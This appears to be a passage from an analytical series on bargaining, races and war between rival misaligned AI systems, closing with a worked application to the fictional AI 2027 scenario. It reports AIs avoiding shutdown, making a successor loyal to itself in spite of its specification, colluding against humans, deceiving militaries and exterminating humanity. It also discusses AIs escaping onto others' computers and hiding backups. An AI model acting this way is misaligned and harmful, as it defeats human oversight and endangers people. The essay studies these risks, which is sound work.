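Strong defences reduce the risk of war after settlement, but they increase the value of arriving first. If nobody can dislodge a settler, a short lead could decide who owns a galaxy for billions of years. According to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), earlier articles in its series also treated an early lead as effectively irreversible, but because they assumed that civilizations could project destructive force between galaxies. So an early start could be valuable whether or not long-range attacks work.

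The race could cause a war before anyone leaves. Suppose A and B are disputing the reachable universe. A is about to launch and would claim 0.9 of it, leaving B with 0.1. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.3, as in the original example. B will therefore attack unless A can convince B that it will get at least 0.3 without fighting. This would be a preventive war, but B would be fighting to avoid losing a race rather than to avoid becoming too weak to fight.

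Like the losses from a war, the waste in a race determines how much room there is for a deal. In the contest for one galaxy, each side gets 0.75 by racing, and the two galaxies are worth 2 in total. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.75 and 1.25 to racing. If the race wasted only 2.5% of the two galaxies, the range would be 0.975 to 1.025.

*on owning galaxies*, a forum post, notes that several misaligned AI systems might respect one another's property rights because this often uses fewer resources than war. It adds that they would have no reason to include humans in the arrangement. For example, the systems might divide up space and each agree to settle only its own part.

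Such a promise would be hard to enforce after launch. If B broke it in a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, A would find out only millions of years later and might be unable to do anything about it. Sandberg therefore qualifies his reassuring estimate of how much a race would waste. He warns that if the groups lost contact without good ground rules, early conflicts or a rush to use resources could destroy far more value than the journeys themselves. He thinks most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰.

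A and B could instead jointly design probes that carry out their agreement by dividing each galaxy on arrival. They could inspect the probes and launch them at the highest practical speed, so that anything either of them sent later to cheat would arrive too late. This requires the same trust and technical skill as building a joint successor, but A and B could do it while they were still close enough to check each other's work.

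Secret launches before the agreement would be harder to rule out. Sandberg mentions one proposed payload of only 30 grams. To send it at 96% of light speed with a perfect braking rocket, B would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly what all the world's power stations generate in four hours. Hiding the use of that much energy would be difficult on Earth today, but it might be easy for an AI that controlled much of the solar system. An agreement to share space would therefore be easiest to verify before either side had built much beyond Earth.

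## Judge how long a conflict would last

A war between A and B might last an hour or centuries. Some people dismiss a centuries-long war, arguing that wars end and that two systems that foresaw an endless war would have no reason to start one.

The objection is partly right. Suppose A and B both think there is a 10% chance that a war would continue until it had used up the whole stock. A's war value falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and B's from 0.3 to 0.27, so the bargaining range widens from 0.2 to 0.28. But a large enough first-strike advantage or shift in power can still cause a war. A system might also bind itself to fight forever because it expects its rival to give in, and then meet a rival that has done the same.

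To estimate how long a war would last, an assessor can ask whether fighting would remove the reason for it.

### How long human wars have lasted

Most wars between states are short, with a median length of about four months according to Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013). But the 10% of wars that were both intense and longer than a year caused 86% of all battle deaths over two centuries. An estimate of the damage can likewise depend mostly on rare long wars. For example, if nine wars in ten lasted four months and the tenth lasted ten years, the tenth would account for 77% of the total time spent fighting.

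Civil wars last much longer. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) estimated a median of 7.1 years for those that began between 1945 and 1999. Wars that grew out of coups or popular revolutions had a median of only 2.1 years, because events in the capital tend to decide them quickly. Rebellions in remote regions are harder to end because, even if the government offers the rebels self-rule, they expect it to take this back once it regains its strength.

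The war might resemble a coup if A tried to seize the data centres B runs on, or a rebellion if B escaped and spread copies of itself across other people's computers. Fearon found that rebels who could sell opium, diamonds or coca tended to fight longer, and a system that could steal computing power during a war might also fight longer.

### Wars that fighting can settle

A war that starts because A doesn't know how strong B is should end once A has learned enough. Slantchev (2003) points out in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* that the two sides only have to agree on how likely each outcome is, not on who would eventually win. A weak side can imitate a strong one by making bold demands, but not for long, because it keeps losing battles. However, battles reveal only the abilities that each side uses. If B is saving an attack that would work only once, A could fight for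 months without learning about it.

A weak side may also have good reason to keep up the pretence. In Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, a government fights rebels who may be either weak or impossible to defeat. Applied to A and B, with invented numbers, the model works as follows:

1. If B is weak, A has a 10% chance of destroying it in each month of fighting. If B is strong, A can never destroy it. A starts out 80% sure that B is weak.
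2. A could offer terms that only a weak B would accept. But by accepting, B would reveal its weakness, and A would then offer less.
3. A weak B therefore fights on, hoping that A will come to think it is strong. A makes no serious offer.
4. Each month that B survives, A becomes less sure that B is weak. If A will offer good terms once its estimate falls to 20%, the war can last up to 27 months.

If A could bind itself to keep its first offer and make offers quickly, there would be almost no fighting. Binding promises can therefore shorten a war over hidden strength as well as prevent one over a shift in power.

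Faster fighting would shorten this war, but less than proportionally. If A could destroy a weak B 30 times as quickly and nothing else changed, the war would last less than a month at most. But a quick victory is also more tempting, so A would keep fighting until it thought there was less than a 1% chance that B was weak. By Fearon's formula, the war could then last up to about two months.

### Wars that fighting doesn't settle

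Learning more about a rival doesn't help if the problem is that nobody can trust it to keep an agreement. Powell thinks this is why missing information is a poor explanation for long wars. A side that fears decline has reason to fight until it has prevented the decline or the decline has happened. In *How Wars End*, Reiter (2010) argues that such a side may refuse limited terms and pursue absolute victory, even when its chances look poor.

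Weisiger tested this on about a hundred wars, using changes in the two sides' relative strength before each war as a sign that one of them feared decline. After small changes, the model predicts a median war of under two months, with about 6% of wars lasting more than a year. After large changes, it predicts a median of about six months, with more than a third lasting over a year. Large changes delayed settlement but brought outright conquest sooner. The overall effect was statistically significant only after Weisiger controlled for other factors such as terrain, so the evidence is only suggestive.

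A preventive war can also create a new reason to keep fighting. Weisiger describes leaders who attack because they fear what a rival will later intend, although the rival never had such intentions. The rival then concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and that no agreement with it is safe. In the worst cases, the rival demands unconditional surrender and a new government. B's equivalent demand would be to retrain or delete A, which A would resist for as long as it could. B might accept less if it could inspect A and see that A had attacked out of fear.

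Destruction can eventually make peace possible even if neither side wins. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) imagine two equally strong sides that each have 30 units of resources and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit from each side and has an 18% chance of making one side collapse. A surprise attack carries no risk of collapse for the attacker, so at first neither side can trust a truce. After 12 battles, there is so little left to win that the threat of a few more battles deters a surprise attack, and the two sides make peace. By then they have lost 24 units between them, twice the value of the prize. Each ends up with 24 units, including its share of the prize, though it could have kept 30 by conceding the whole prize at the start. The chance that neither side collapses before then is only about 9%.

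These two sides could have made peace after five battles if each had believed the other would respond to a surprise attack by fighting to the end. But each knows the other will settle at the first opportunity, so a surprise attack risks only a short war. Two AI systems that are good at making peace could have the same problem.

If AI systems go to war because they are committed to incompatible demands, the war would last as long as they remain committed. People who have staked their reputation on a demand can find an excuse to drop it, and when they die, their successors can decide whether to keep it. But an AI system could make its commitment last indefinitely by copying it into every backup and successor.

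An expiry date on a commitment would limit the damage, and the demand could still be almost as effective. Suppose A binds itself to demand 0.7 of the stock instead of 0.6, and each side loses 0.02 for every month of fighting. B would lose 0.1 by giving in, so it does better to hold out if A's commitment lasts less than five months. A six-month commitment therefore works as well as an endless one if B is free to give in. If B has bound itself too, each side loses 0.12 in six months of fighting, whereas they could lose everything in an endless war. But A might choose a much longer period if it didn't know how long B could hold out.

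### Unstable alliances among three or more systems

A conflict among three systems can continue because the alliances keep changing. Suppose any two of A, B and C can take everything from the third without losing anything, and the third survives. A and B start with half the stock each, and C has nothing. C can offer A more than half to join it against B. Whichever system is left with nothing can then make a similar offer.

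| New alliance | Why its members agree | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (at the start) | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and C | A gains 0.10 and C gains 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B and C | B gains 0.50 and C gains 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | A gains 0.40 and B gains 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

C can now offer A half the stock, and the alliances can keep changing in this way without end. As in the earlier three-way example, no other starting division would be stable either. If each change of alliance destroyed a tenth of the remaining stock, only 35% of the original would be left after ten changes.

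More destructive wars could stop this cycle. If all three systems held equal shares, no pair could gain by attacking the third if the attack destroyed more than a third of the stock. The half-and-half division is more fragile. A and C together hold only half the stock, so they would gain from an attack unless it destroyed at least half. Leaving one system with nothing therefore makes peace harder to keep, provided that system can still fight.

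Foresight could also keep an alliance together. Suppose the stock produces benefits every year, and A gets half of them while it stays loyal to B. A expects that if it betrays B, the alliances will keep changing and leave it with a third of the benefits on average. A will then turn down an offer from C of 60% of this year's benefits, as long as it values each year at more than 37.5% of the year before. If C offers nearly everything, that threshold rises to about 75%. But A also has to believe that B will turn down similar offers.

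The division could also be stabilised in other ways. All three systems could bind themselves to it, or each could build defences strong enough to hold off the other two. The cycle would also stop if C, without any resources, were too weak to be a useful ally, although A and B would then have to keep the peace between themselves. If A were stronger than B, B would have a reason to protect C, because B might need C's help later.

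In Weisiger's data, wars with more participants did not clearly last longer. But the typical war had only two, so this is weak evidence about alliances among several AI systems.

### The cost of an armed peace

Even if A and B never fight, they might waste a large part of the stock on deterring each other. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost the United States so much that it would "either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. Powell uses this case to illustrate how the costs of peace mentioned earlier can make war the cheaper option.

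Suppose the stock produces benefits worth 1 every year. Each side loses 0.05 a year to deterrence for as long as the peace lasts. In a war, each side loses 0.5 once, and the winner no longer has to deter anyone. Whether A and B choose war or deterrence then depends on how much they care about the future.

| Each year is worth less than the last by | Total cost of deterrence to each side | Cost of war to each side | Cheaper option |
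|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | Armed peace |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | War |
| 1% | 5.00 | 0.50 | War |

At a 5% discount rate, all the benefits together are worth 20. Under a 0.6/0.4 split, an armed peace is worth 11 to A and 7 to B, while war is worth 11.5 and 7.5, so both would rather fight. Patience makes war more attractive here because patient systems would have to spend resources on deterrence for longer. This contradicts the common assumption that patient systems are more peaceful because they have more to lose from a broken agreement.

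This calculation holds only if the damage from war is temporary. If a war reduced the benefits in every later year, patient systems would care about that too. The war would also have to be decisive, since a winner that still feared the loser's hidden copies would have to keep spending on defence. A and B would do better than under either option if they could verify that both had disarmed. The United States and the Soviet Union maintained an armed peace for decades without a direct war, so high spending on deterrence doesn't make war inevitable. An assessor should still count that spending as a cost of conflict.

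### Why AI wars might be shorter or longer than human ones

The best reason to expect short wars is that one side might win before the other could organise a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI system that attacks its rivals as soon as it can. Only one system survives if the leader's attack takes less time to prepare than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the lag averages 60 days, attack preparation 6 days and defence preparation 3 days, a single survivor is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the chance is about 0.3%. The model leaves out deals between the systems, so it is better evidence about how long a war would last than about whether one would happen.

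A and B could also end a war by building a joint successor, as described earlier. Heavy losses might make both more willing to try. But they would need a ceasefire long enough to build and inspect the successor, and each might suspect the other of using the ceasefire to prepare an attack.

Backups could make a war between AIs last much longer. Suppose B has hidden 20 backup copies of itself, and A has a 90% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, A has only about a 12% chance of finding them all. Any copy that A missed could restart the war if it later gained access to enough computers.

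AI systems might also lack the pressures that lead people to stop fighting. Weisiger found that wars tended to be shorter when the losing side was more democratic. After the First World War, French colonial officials fought Turkish nationalists for control of Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey, and kept most news of the war from the French public. The French parliament still cut the military budget, and France withdrew in 1921. An AI system that had escaped its makers' control would have no parliament to cut its budget. But if it cared about its own losses, it would still settle once further fighting was worth less to it than the terms on offer.

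Human wars can also end because new leaders want different things. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, could use error correction to preserve their goals, and might undo any change by returning to an earlier version. If A and B fought because of what they wanted, such as each other's ruin, the war might have no natural end. Assadi also suggests that competition could change what digital minds want. In a long war, the copies that fought best might survive and multiply, and they might be less willing to make peace than the systems that started it.

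## Apply the checks to the rival systems in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of the arrival of superhuman AI, with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American and a Chinese company each build a misaligned AI, and the two systems make a peace that harms humanity. The story is detailed enough for an assessor to work through every check.

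### What happens in the race ending

OpenBrain, the fictional American company, builds Agent-4, which wants roughly to keep doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, has misaligned goals that are "somewhat different" from Agent-5's. A footnote in *AI 2027* says the details of the Chinese side's goals "didn't seem important". In the other ending, DeepCent-2 wants to accumulate power, computers and certain kinds of information forever.

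In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%. DeepCent is two months behind, and three months behind by November. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond the best human experts in every field by the middle of that year.

AI 2027 describes the negotiation between the two systems in part of one sentence, in which they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm. In 2029 the AIs propose a treaty under which both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that runs on jointly designed hardware. The public believes that Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it serves the two AIs. In 2030 it wipes out humanity with biological weapons.

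### The checks in order

The scenario gives no odds for a war between the systems. Suppose, for illustration, that Agent-5 would win with probability 0.7 and that each side's losses from war would equal 0.15 of everything at stake. If chances of winning were proportional to computing power, Agent-5's would be 20/30, or about 0.67. Under the illustrative numbers, war is worth 0.55 to Agent-5 and 0.15 to DeepCent-2, so both prefer any settlement that gives Agent-5 between 0.55 and 0.85.

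Both systems seem to want resources without limit, which leaves that range intact, and neither shows spite. However, Agent-5's purpose includes eliminating threats to Agent-4, and a rival superintelligence is an obvious threat. The range would close only if getting rid of DeepCent-2 were worth more than about 0.43 of the stock to Agent-5.

Agent-5 seems cautious about gambles. In December 2027 it decides against an open coup because humans could probably still switch it off. Even if both systems liked gambles enough to value resources by the square of their share, they could both accept a deal giving one system about 0.59 to 0.62 of the resources, assuming the winner of a fight would keep 0.7 of the stock and the loser would get nothing.

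Hidden strength is a greater danger. DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is trying to do, but AI 2027 doesn't explain how either system learns how much the other would lose in a war. Suppose that, as far as Agent-5 knows, DeepCent-2 is equally likely to lose 0 or 0.3 by fighting, so the average is still 0.15. If Agent-5 could make one final offer, it would do best to offer almost nothing and accept a 50% risk of war.

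The weapons could also create a first-strike advantage. *AI 2027* lists ideas such as undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines and small drones that spies could smuggle close to data centres. No division would be stable if Agent-5's chance of winning were more than 0.30 higher when it struck first than when DeepCent-2 did.

Incompatible demands look less likely than usual because, with these numbers, dividing the stock by strength and sharing the gains from peace equally both give Agent-5 0.7 of the stock. But if war cost Agent-5 only 0.05 and DeepCent-2 0.25, sharing the gains equally would give Agent-5 0.8, and the two systems could disagree about which rule to use.

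The scenario assumes that both systems are skilled at bargaining. Neither system cares about its maker's quarrel except as a way to get weapons. A single successor would also have no rival to race into space.

If war broke out, it could be short. In the earlier model of a leading AI attacking its rivals, a three-month lead leaves one survivor if the leader can prepare its attack within that time. Hidden data centres could make the war last much longer.

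### Why the deal needs a binding mechanism

The checks so far mostly favour peace, but DeepCent-2 is falling further behind. Suppose its chance of winning drops from 0.3 this year to 0.1 next year. Suppose also that this year's benefits are worth 1, all later benefits together are worth F, and Agent-5 makes all the later offers.

1. If DeepCent-2 fights now, it can expect (0.3 − 0.15) × (1 + F), or 0.15(1 + F).
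2. If it waits, it gets at most 1, and only if Agent-5 hands over everything this year. From next year a war would leave it worse off than surrender, so Agent-5 would offer it nothing.
3. Fighting is therefore better if 0.15(1 + F) is more than 1, which means that F is more than about 5.7.

Systems that plan to spread through space would surely give the future far more weight than that. Such patience also makes small shifts in power dangerous. If F were 100, a fall from 0.30 to 0.29 would be enough to make DeepCent-2 attack.

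Promising DeepCent-2 a modest share of the later benefits could prevent this. DeepCent-2 needs at least 0.15 to give up fighting now, and Agent-5 would leave it up to 0.25 rather than fight next year. If DeepCent-2 were due 0.2, Agent-5 would have no reason to attack. But Agent-5 could still threaten to attack, and DeepCent-2 would by then be too weak to refuse a new demand, so the mechanism has to stop Agent-5 from reopening the deal.

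### Whether the story earns its peace

Kokotajlo and colleagues do describe such a mechanism in *AI 2027*. They argue that anyone able to align a superintelligence with a written specification could also align one with a treaty. Both sides would then monitor each other while the new system replaced the old ones. If one side broke the treaty when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the replaced 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

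Surprisingly little replacement is needed before Agent-5 does better by keeping a deal than by going to war. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the chips, and Agent-5 has already reached its later strength of 0.9. Before the replacement starts, war is worth 0.75 to Agent-5, so it would break a deal that gave it 0.7. Once about 6% of its chips run Consensus-1, war is worth less than 0.7, so it would keep that deal. At 30%, war is worth 0.48.

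The timing is harder to defend. The systems reach their secret agreement in 2028, but the replacement doesn't happen until 2029. Agent-5 is pulling ahead during that time, and nothing in the story forces it to keep the agreement. On these numbers, DeepCent-2 should have attacked in 2028 or insisted on starting the replacement immediately.

Two explanations are possible, though the story gives neither. A war might have exposed both systems while humans could still shut them down. If that risk raised DeepCent-2's cost of war to 0.30, it would have had no reason to attack. The arms build-up might also have kept China strong enough to resist new demands.

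DeepCent-2 also has to trust a successor that a much more capable rival helped to design. Earlier in the scenario, OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to build a successor that follows the company's specification. Agent-4 instead makes the successor loyal to Agent-4, and the weaker AIs monitoring the work fail to prevent this. Agent-5 could do the same with the successor it designs with DeepCent-2.

The risk of betrayal might not lead to war, though. If the treaty promised DeepCent-2 0.3, it would still do better by signing than by fighting if it thought the chance of being cheated out of everything was below 50%. If its chance of winning had fallen to 0.1, it would accept almost any treaty. The story therefore gives good reason to think the two systems would avoid war once the replacement was under way, but weaker reason to think DeepCent-2 would get the "real compromise" Kokotajlo and colleagues describe.

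### Which inputs change the verdict

With no binding deal and a heavily weighted future, the verdict is that DeepCent-2 attacks. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | DeepCent-2 no longer attacks if |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the future | Far more than the present | It is below about 5.7 times the present |
| DeepCent-2's share of later benefits | 0 | It can count on at least 0.15 |
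| DeepCent-2's cost of war | 0.15 | It is at least 0.30 |
| DeepCent-2's chance of winning now | 0.3 | It is already 0.15 or less |
| DeepCent-2's chance of winning later | 0.1 | It hardly falls from 0.3 |
| Binding mechanism | None | One is available, promises it 0.3 and is more than 50% likely to be honest |

A rival that is already very weak is therefore less dangerous than one that is still strong but about to fall behind. In the story, the White House has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies, which would raise its share of world computing power to 50%. If chances of winning matched shares of computing power, DeepCent-2 would have a one in six chance. It would attack only if it gave the future more than 59 times as much weight as the present.

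Even with a good mechanism, a large first-strike advantage or uncertainty about how much the other side would lose by fighting could lead to war before the replacement began. Moderate hostility or a moderate taste for gambling would matter much less, since the bargaining range is 0.30 wide.

### What critics and the authors have since written

The forum post *AI 2027 Response* criticizes the deal most directly. It argues that an AI's values are bound up with its whole architecture, so extracting them well enough to build them into a successor might take too much computation. The two systems might then prefer to fight, or to sign a "Russian roulette" contract that eliminates one of them at random.

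The objection is serious, but *AI 2027* partly answers it. Agent-4 can't work out which of its own preferences are its real goals either, so it designs Agent-5 to protect it and leaves most of the question open. Consensus-1 could likewise protect both systems and divide resources between them without fully settling what their goals are. A roulette contract would avoid describing anyone's goals, but it has the same weakness as the lotteries discussed earlier, since attacking would still be worth 0.55 to Agent-5 if it lost the draw.

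Other discussion has focused on humans. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo asked for an alternative story in which the American and Chinese AIs are unable to take over. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, writes that China might consider a preventive strike on American data centres if America were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China. He suggests that this could also create an opening for a deal, and leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

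The governments in the story fail to make that deal. In November 2027 China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In the other ending of *AI 2027*, talks fail partly because neither government is convinced that verification would stop the other from cheating. The AIs face a similar shift in power but reach a deal, mainly because Kokotajlo and colleagues give them a way to bind themselves. China doesn't attack in either ending, so even in the story a failed negotiation doesn't always lead to war.

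In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published the follow-up scenario mentioned at the start, which describes much of what happens between the agreement and the replacement. At first, Agent-4 and the Chinese system, now called Deep-2, cooperate because each needs the other to seize power. They later make a deal with Elara-3, an American system aligned with its makers. The chips needed to run Consensus-1 take nearly a year to manufacture. For the first few months, the treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cuts the fast connections between the remaining chips. Auditors then use devices to confirm that servers aren't training AI, which replaces these crude measures, and data centres gradually come back online.

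The shares in that deal don't match each side's strength. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at 10%, yet they get 75% of space between them. If Elara-3 would win the other 90% of the time, it would have to value avoiding war at 65% or more of everything at stake to accept the remaining 25%. That is plausible only because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill, dislikes risk and gets to keep Earth. Two misaligned systems would probably divide space more nearly in proportion to their strength.

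The follow-up also discusses the risk of failure more openly. Its main author considers both success and a breakdown leading to world war plausible, and chose success largely because it was easier to model, so the peaceful ending is weak evidence that peace is likely. Kokotajlo commented that events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that there might have been a third world war instead. He also said he hadn't previously thought carefully about two misaligned AIs cooperating in those circumstances.

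Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a newer plan by Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues. They called for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread development that might otherwise take one year over perhaps a decade. If DeepCent-2's chance of winning fell from 0.3 to 0.1 over ten years, by 0.02 a year, it would attack only if it valued the future more than about 42 times as much as the present, up from 5.7. A system that planned to use the resources of space for billions of years might still attack, but the slowdown would give both sides more time to start replacing their chips before one had pulled far ahead.
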